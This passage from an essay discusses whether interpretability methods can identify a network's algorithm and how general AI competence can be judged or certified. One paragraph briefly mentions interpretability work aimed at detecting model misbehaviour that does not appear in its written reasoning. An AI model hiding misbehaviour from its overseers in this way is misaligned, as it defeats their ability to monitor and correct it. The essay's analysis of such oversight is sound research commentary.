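Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms on their network. Both scored 100% on interchange interventions, and each fitted several different groups of neurons. They then started from the network instead of an algorithm and looked for smaller circuits within it that could do the whole task alone. They found many that did so perfectly, and each had several consistent interpretations.

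A network with only four possible inputs gives an experimenter few ways to tell candidate explanations apart, so larger networks might have fewer explanations that fit perfectly. But nobody can list every candidate for a large network, and finding one that fits doesn't show that it is the only one. Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could settle for an explanation that lets them predict and control the network's behaviour, or require an explanation to meet several independent criteria.

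One such criterion could be how easily a network learns something new. In *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm*, Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters trained 100 small networks to compute 2*x* + 2. A network could double *x* and then add 2, or add 1 and then double. Both methods give the same result. The researchers could also read both 2*x* and *x* + 1 from every hidden layer, so finding an intermediate result didn't reveal which method a network used.

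They then retrained each network on related tasks. A network that doubles first should learn 4*x* + 2 faster than 4*x* + 4, because it only has to change the doubling, while one that adds first should learn 4*x* + 4 faster, because that is 4(*x* + 1). Of the 100 networks, 13 matched the prediction for doubling first in at least five of six such comparisons, and 54 matched the prediction for adding first equally often. By chance, only about 22 networks would have been this consistent in either direction.

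Evans had proposed similar evidence about speakers, based on which sentences they learn or lose together. But 33 of the networks fitted neither method consistently. Morrison and colleagues also built a network whose learning speed indicated one algorithm and whose internal parts indicated another. They consider the possibility that learning speed, rather than the internal parts, defines which algorithm a network uses.

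### Mappings that do the work themselves

To say that a group of neurons stores a carry, we need a mapping from the neurons' activity to "carry" or "no carry". Denis Sutter and colleagues, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), proved that if the mapping can be as complicated as we like, any network fits any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. They also found mappings that scored 100% on interchange interventions for a language task, even though the models had random weights and couldn't do the task.

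The carry example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network looks up its answers and has no carry, but we want to show that setting the carry to 1 in 41 + 32 makes it answer 83. The network's internal state consists of many continuous numbers, so countless states that no real question produces also lead to the answer 83. We choose one and define the mapping so that it translates this state as "41 + 32 with a carry of 1". When we put the network into that state, it answers 83, as predicted. If we do the same for every other combination, the network passes every test, even though the mapping does the carrying and the network only supplies enough different states.

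Philosophers have had a similar argument about ordinary objects. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, because we can pair the object's successive states with the automaton's. David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a proper pairing must also hold under conditions that did not occur, and that separate parts of the computation must correspond to separate parts of the object. Interventions test the first requirement, but Sutter and colleagues' result shows that passing these tests does not establish that a network implements an algorithm when the mapping is unrestricted.

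The natural response is to restrict the mapping. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search, which only rotates the space of neural activity and then assigns separate directions to the algorithm's variables. A rotation can't add or carry, so if the transfers work, the network must be doing more of the calculation. Sutter and colleagues reply that this restriction assumes networks store information in such a simple form, and that interventions don't identify an algorithm without some such assumption.

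The assumption can also be too strict. A mapping that had to represent every number as a distance along one direction would miss the circles that Nanda and colleagues found. Kantamneni and Tegmark allowed circles but limited their helix to nine terms, then checked whether this left too much freedom. They found that a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no causal effect on the answers, and that one fitted to only some of the numbers also worked for others. An unrestricted mapping could match any order, so these checks are good evidence that the helix is in the model and not just in the researchers' description.

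A restriction of this kind has to come from somewhere other than the tests, like the limit on the number of states in a test of finite automata. Researchers have only partial evidence about which restrictions are right for neural networks.

### How far full explanations have come

Nanda and colleagues needed a lot of manual work to explain one small network, and doubted that the approach would extend to large ones without automation. In December 2025, Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their interpretability team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to more practical problems.

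A year later, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. It now prioritises work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. Lindsey's reasons include a growing need to investigate real incidents and a concern that models' outputs and written reasoning will reveal fewer problems as models become more capable. These reasons for changing priorities don't show that full explanation is impossible.

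*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), another Anthropic study, describes one of the obstacles. Because a network squeezes many connections into limited space, strong weights can connect parts that never work together. Someone who read the weights as program code would mistake such a weight for a step in the algorithm, even after correctly identifying what every part represents.

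Researchers at the company Goodfire are more optimistic. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the early evidence that neurons respond to arbitrary mixtures, and that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an early image model were easy to interpret, but at least 99% were after ordinary improvements to the design. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons in language models are predictable and have short descriptions.

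If they are right, finding the parts of an algorithm will become much easier, but researchers will still have to show that the parts form a general algorithm. Nikankin and colleagues had already found simple descriptions for 91% of the neurons important to a model's arithmetic, and they concluded from those descriptions that the model had no general algorithm for it.

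## Judging general competence

A claim of general competence covers an open range of tasks, such as drafting contracts, repairing engines and proving theorems. Nobody has a complete list of these tasks, and people disagree about which answers are right for many of them, whereas everyone agrees on the right answers in addition. Much of the recent debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly the idea of a machine as broadly capable as a person.

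### Why no system can solve every problem

The simplest definition of general competence is the ability to solve any problem. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that this definition is either impossible to meet or nearly empty. If "any problem" includes every halting question, no program can meet it. If we leave such problems out, a claim of general competence depends entirely on which problems remain.

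Turing told the London Mathematical Society in 1947 that theorems of this kind limit how intelligent a machine can be only if the machine must never make a mistake.

Majumdar also rejects two short definitions. "Human-level intelligence" is unclear because people differ greatly, and everyone fails at large sums that are easy for machines. "Able to learn any task" conflicts with the no-free-lunch theorem.

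Majumdar therefore defines AGI relative to a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way of scoring performance from 0 to 1, and a budget of time and other resources. The basic requirement is breadth, which means reaching a set score on all but a small share of the tasks. For example, an assistant might have to score at least 0.8 on 95% of the jobs an accountant's office receives, spending no more than an hour on each.

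The system must meet eight more requirements. It must learn within a task, do better on new tasks after practising on others, combine its skills and cope with small changes to a task. It must also pursue goals, benefit from tools, accurately judge its chances of success and respect constraints.

Majumdar uses the requirement about practice to exclude a "bag of independent skills", which is much the same as a collection of special cases. But if the same tasks recur, a system that only stored its solutions would also improve with practice. The requirement about tools excludes too much, because a system that already did every task perfectly without tools could not improve its score by using them.

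Whether a system qualifies depends on how often each task comes up. A system that writes good contracts but bad poems has enough breadth if every task is a contract, but not if every task is a poem. Majumdar overstates this result by adding that an arbitrarily small change in these frequencies can disqualify a system. If a system fails on 1% of tasks and the limit is 5%, a shift of less than four percentage points can't take it over the limit.

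### Can a program certify general intelligence?

Majumdar also argues that no program can certify general intelligence. Such a program would take a description of any system and always stop with a correct answer about whether the system qualifies. Majumdar reasons that the answer depends only on how the system behaves, and that some systems qualify while others don't. Rice's theorem shows that no program can decide such a property for arbitrary programs.

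This argument has a gap. The proof of Rice's theorem uses a program that first runs some machine M until it halts. That program could exceed any budget, and Majumdar considers only systems that stay within one.

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, had already explained why resource limits matter, in reply to a 2021 paper by Alfonseca and colleagues. That paper used Rice's theorem to argue that no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Suppose intelligence requires answering within some time limit. Adding enough useless loops to any intelligent program then makes it too slow to count as intelligent, like a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question, even though it still computes the same function. Intelligence therefore doesn't depend only on the function a program computes, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Fox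 concludes that whether intelligence is decidable remains unproven.

As Fox recognises, a property outside the scope of Rice's theorem can still be undecidable. For any machine M, M's adder runs M for *x* + *y* steps and gives the right sum unless M has halted. Every such adder finishes within a predictable time limit that grows with *x* and *y*, but no program can decide which of these adders are always right.

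Allowing some failures makes certification much easier. Suppose the limit on failures is 5%, a program can list the tasks with their probabilities and score the system's work, and the system always responds to a given task in the same way. We run the system on one task after another and add up the probabilities of the tasks it fails. If the total exceeds 5%, the system doesn't have enough breadth. We can conclude that it has enough once the untried tasks are together too improbable to take the total above 5%. One of these must eventually happen unless the failure rate is exactly 5%.

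An undecidable case must therefore lie exactly on the limit. For example, a system might fail on exactly 5% of tasks, and would fail on more if M ever halted. Such cases don't matter to someone choosing an accountant.

Working through the tasks in order could take too long, but a tester can draw them at random. If the system passes 59 in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 5%. Majumdar argues that no finite record can settle the question for every set of probabilities. But the proof compares two cases that a tester could tell apart, because in one of them a task that the system fails comes up more than 5% of the time and would probably appear among the 59.

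The same limits apply to calculators and people. No program can certify every correct adding program, yet a short proof shows that the program that adds by carrying digits is correct. If programs could imitate human brains, Majumdar's argument would apply to people too, but employers would still have as much reason to trust a good accountant.

Majumdar concludes that a machine can't improve itself by a method that relies on certifying its own general intelligence. This would not follow even if the theorem were sound, because a machine that designs its successor has to judge only that design, and it can choose one it knows how to check.

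### Turing's test and the breadth of evidence

The Turing test doesn't need a list of tasks, because the judge can ask about anything. The machine has to match people rather than be perfect, so a wrong sum can make it more convincing. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the answer given for 34,957 + 70,764 is 105,621 instead of 105,721, which looks like a dropped carry.

Block's machine, which replies from stored conversations, shows that passing the Turing test doesn't guarantee intelligence. Turing's best reply is that we judge other people by what they say and do, and we don't usually doubt that they think.

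Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks take a similar approach in a 2026 comment in *Nature*. They argue that the best current systems can do many of the clever things people do, across many kinds of problem, and would have satisfied Turing. They conclude that "by reasonable standards… we have artificial systems that are generally intelligent" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

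*Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the four slip from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence". The difference matters because many people use AGI to mean a machine that can do nearly everything a person can, and a system can be good at many kinds of task without meeting that standard. Defenders of the comment can reply that every person also has large gaps in ability, and nobody concludes that people lack general intelligence.

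Success on many kinds of task is good evidence that a system isn't relying on a few narrow tricks. It is weaker evidence against a large collection of heuristics, like those Nikankin and colleagues found in language models, because such a collection could also succeed on many kinds of task.

### Learning new skills

François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given what it knew at the start and how much experience it had.

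Chollet's ARC test consists of puzzles with coloured grids. The solver sees a few examples of one grid turning into another, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. If one system needs three examples to learn a rule and another needs three million, the first scores higher on Chollet's measure, even if both end up equally skilled.

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, found that language models' ARC scores poorly predicted which models people prefer and how well they do practical tasks. Chollet could reply that the measure concerns tasks a system hasn't seen, and that success on familiar tasks doesn't reliably predict success on those. A harder problem is that we need to know what a system has already seen, which outsiders can rarely establish for a model trained on much of the web.

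Dhar and colleagues propose measuring generality directly, starting from average performance over a range of tasks. An average hides which tasks a system fails. Two systems might each succeed on 80% of tasks, but one fails only the hardest fifth while the other fails an unpredictable mixture. They therefore plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the curve.

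Under this formula, a more capable system can get a lower generality score. Suppose one system succeeds at everything up to difficulty 1 and another at everything up to difficulty 2, and each fails at everything beyond its limit. The first scores about 3.5 and the second about 1.2. The curve itself is more useful because a tester can see where the successes stop.

### Deutsch's demand for an explanation

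In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that judging whether a program is a genuine artificial intelligence always depends on an explanation of how it works. From behaviour alone, a judge can't tell whether the program or its programmers created the knowledge in its answers.

For Deutsch, the essential ability is creating new explanations, and nobody can specify it by listing acceptable outputs. Suppose we want a program to explain dark matter, the unseen matter that astronomers infer from its gravity. If we could list the acceptable explanations, we would already have created them, so the program's answer wouldn't be new.

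However, we can often recognise a good answer without knowing it in advance. A proof checker can accept a proof that nobody has thought of before, and physicists could compare a program's theory of dark matter with their observations. Deutsch could reply that fitting the observations isn't enough, since the "grue" hypothesis also fits every emerald examined so far. Someone would still have to judge whether the theory explains anything.

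People also met Deutsch's standard only in part, if at all, when they first judged each other competent. They knew nothing about neurons, though they could assume that other people's minds worked much like their own. We can't assume this about a language model, and researchers can't yet fully explain how a large one works.

### Landgrebe and Smith's denial

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that no machine will ever have general intelligence. Their argument depends on the idea of an ergodic process. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once.

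They borrow an example of a process that isn't ergodic. Each round of a gamble multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Average wealth across many players grows by 5% a round, but a typical player loses about 5%. After 100 rounds, expected wealth is about 131 times the original stake, while a typical player has about 0.5% of it left.

Landgrebe and Smith think that human beings and their surroundings are non-ergodic in complicated ways, so no sample of past behaviour adequately represents the future. The usual guarantees in machine learning apply only when new questions come from the same population as the training data. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that machines can't learn to handle open-ended situations as people do.

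One objection is that the brain is a physical system, so a computer could in principle simulate it. Landgrebe and Smith agree that the mind is physical, but reply that nobody could obtain the necessary equations or measure the starting state of about 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles.

But people also learn from a past that may not represent the future, and Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains can respond well to new situations without preparation. So the lack of a statistical guarantee doesn't imply failure. To rule out intelligent machines, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that a machine could match human competence only by modelling the whole system that produces it, and a calculator can do an accountant's sums without such a model.

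They can reply that arithmetic is a "logic system", which explicit equations can describe, and that a conversation isn't. Success in mathematics doesn't refute that reply, but it does count against their further prediction that machines won't cope with sequences of words or symbols that weren't in their training material.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's new proof that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced. Nobody had previously excluded zeros from any strip of fixed width in the region where they might lie.

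### How many problems did the system try?

The zeta function proof is one of the successes OpenAI published. Each correct proof shows that the model could solve that problem, however many others it failed to solve. But to work out how often the model succeeds, we also need to know how many problems it tried.

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented "a selection of ten results". Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had spent money on without solving.

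If someone had fixed the ten problems in advance and the model had solved them all, we could say with 95% confidence that it would solve at least 74% of similar problems. If someone chose the ten afterwards from the problems it had solved, a much lower rate would fit equally well, because a model that solves 1% of problems will solve ten, on average, if it tries 1,000.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model made progress on about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or about 6% of those tried.

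These are impressive rates for open problems. The failures are weak evidence against the model's generality, since mathematicians hadn't solved those problems either. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. Both rates could be accurate if they came from different sets of problems, so it's hard to interpret either without a description of the problems.

Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, thought the results might be a step towards AGI, or might come from clever use of proof-checking software and artificial training data in a field where computers can check the answers, "with no generality whatsoever". Knowing that the model tried 4,000 problems doesn't settle this, because they were all mathematical.

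A list of problems fixed in advance prevents this kind of selection. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running a model on all ten problems in a challenge posed by leading experts. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* says its collection of open problems is partly meant to provide a "denominator" for AI results, so readers can compare successes with the number of problems available.

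Companies can also select among systems. Landgrebe and Smith cite a study of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers from two models. The study found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best one. If a company tests 20 equally good versions, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 19 points too high on average.

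Faulty tests can make scores too high or too low. OpenAI examined 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software faults, that a strong model had not solved consistently. It found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the published solutions from memory.

Landgrebe and Smith use this audit to argue that high scores are poor evidence of general intelligence. Memorised solutions raise scores, but tests that reject correct solutions lower them. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flaws in a test don't show that a model lacks the ability being tested, and that benchmark failures don't prove their claim that AGI is impossible.

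### Checking answers instead of the system

If we can check each answer as it arrives, we don't need to know whether the system follows a general algorithm. In 1977 the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds described a fast check for the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The standard method for multiplying two matrices, each with *n* rows and *n* columns, takes *n*³ multiplications.

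Suppose a program gives *C* as the product. We pick a column *r* of random 0s and 1s and compare *A*(*Br*) with *Cr*. This requires multiplying a matrix by a single column three times, which takes at most 3*n*² multiplications. If *C* is the right product, the two results always agree.

For example, let *A* have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let *B* have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program gives 51 instead of 50. There are four choices of *r*.

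| *r* | *Br* | *A*(*Br*) | *Cr* | Error found? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | no |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | no |
| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | yes |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | yes |

For any wrong product, at least half of the possible columns *r* reveal the error. Suppose *C* is wrong in row *i*, column *j*. Changing only the *j*th entry of *r* from 0 to 1 changes row *i* of *A*(*Br*) and of *Cr* by different amounts, so the two can't agree both before and after the change.

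A wrong product has less than a one-in-a-million chance of passing 20 independent rounds. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, these rounds take at most 60 million multiplications, compared with a billion for the standard method. The guarantee applies to any program and any pair of matrices, because we choose *r* at random after the program has given its answer. We learn nothing about the program's next answer, but we can check that answer the same way.

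Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan introduced a general definition of a program checker in 1989. A checker receives an input and a program's output for it, and can run the program on other inputs. If the program is right on every input, the checker must almost always accept the output. If the output is wrong, the checker must almost always reject it. If the output is right but the program makes mistakes on other inputs, the checker may do either. Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to be faster than the program, so that it couldn't just solve the problem again.

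One of their checkers is for a program that tests whether two networks are the same apart from their labels. If the program answers "different", the checker runs the label-shuffling test that Leitsch and colleagues described, with the program as the prover. If it answers "the same", the checker uses further queries to match the points of one network to those of the other, then verifies the matching.

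A proof assistant can check a mathematical proof regardless of how it was found. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's October results came with complete proofs in Lean, one such assistant. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated the argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Lean would not accept a proof that depended on such an error.

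Lean can't determine whether the formal statement expresses the problem mathematicians wanted to solve, so people have to check this. For the zeta function, the statement is nine lines long and uses the definition from Lean's standard mathematical library, which leaves little room for a mismatch.

Many tasks have no check as good as these.

| Task | Available check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
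| Multiplying matrices | Freivalds's test | a small chance of missing an error |
| Proving a theorem | proof assistant | whether the formal statement is the intended one |
| Writing software | running tests | behaviour on untested inputs |
| Deciding that a machine never halts | a proof, if someone finds one | whether the answer is right when nobody has a proof |
| Forecasting an election | waiting for the result | whether the forecast was good or lucky |
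| Giving strategic advice | expert judgement | whether other advice would have worked better |

OpenAI notes that even in mathematics, the First Proof answers are hard to verify without expert review. Its researchers told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI will be loosely specified and hard to mark as right or wrong.

Some developers use other AI models as judges, which is much cheaper than asking experts. But Landgrebe and Smith cite studies in which these judges favoured longer answers and were influenced by citations and formatting, whether or not the content was right. When a task has no reliable check, users must rely on evidence about the system itself, such as how it performed on similar tasks that experts could judge.
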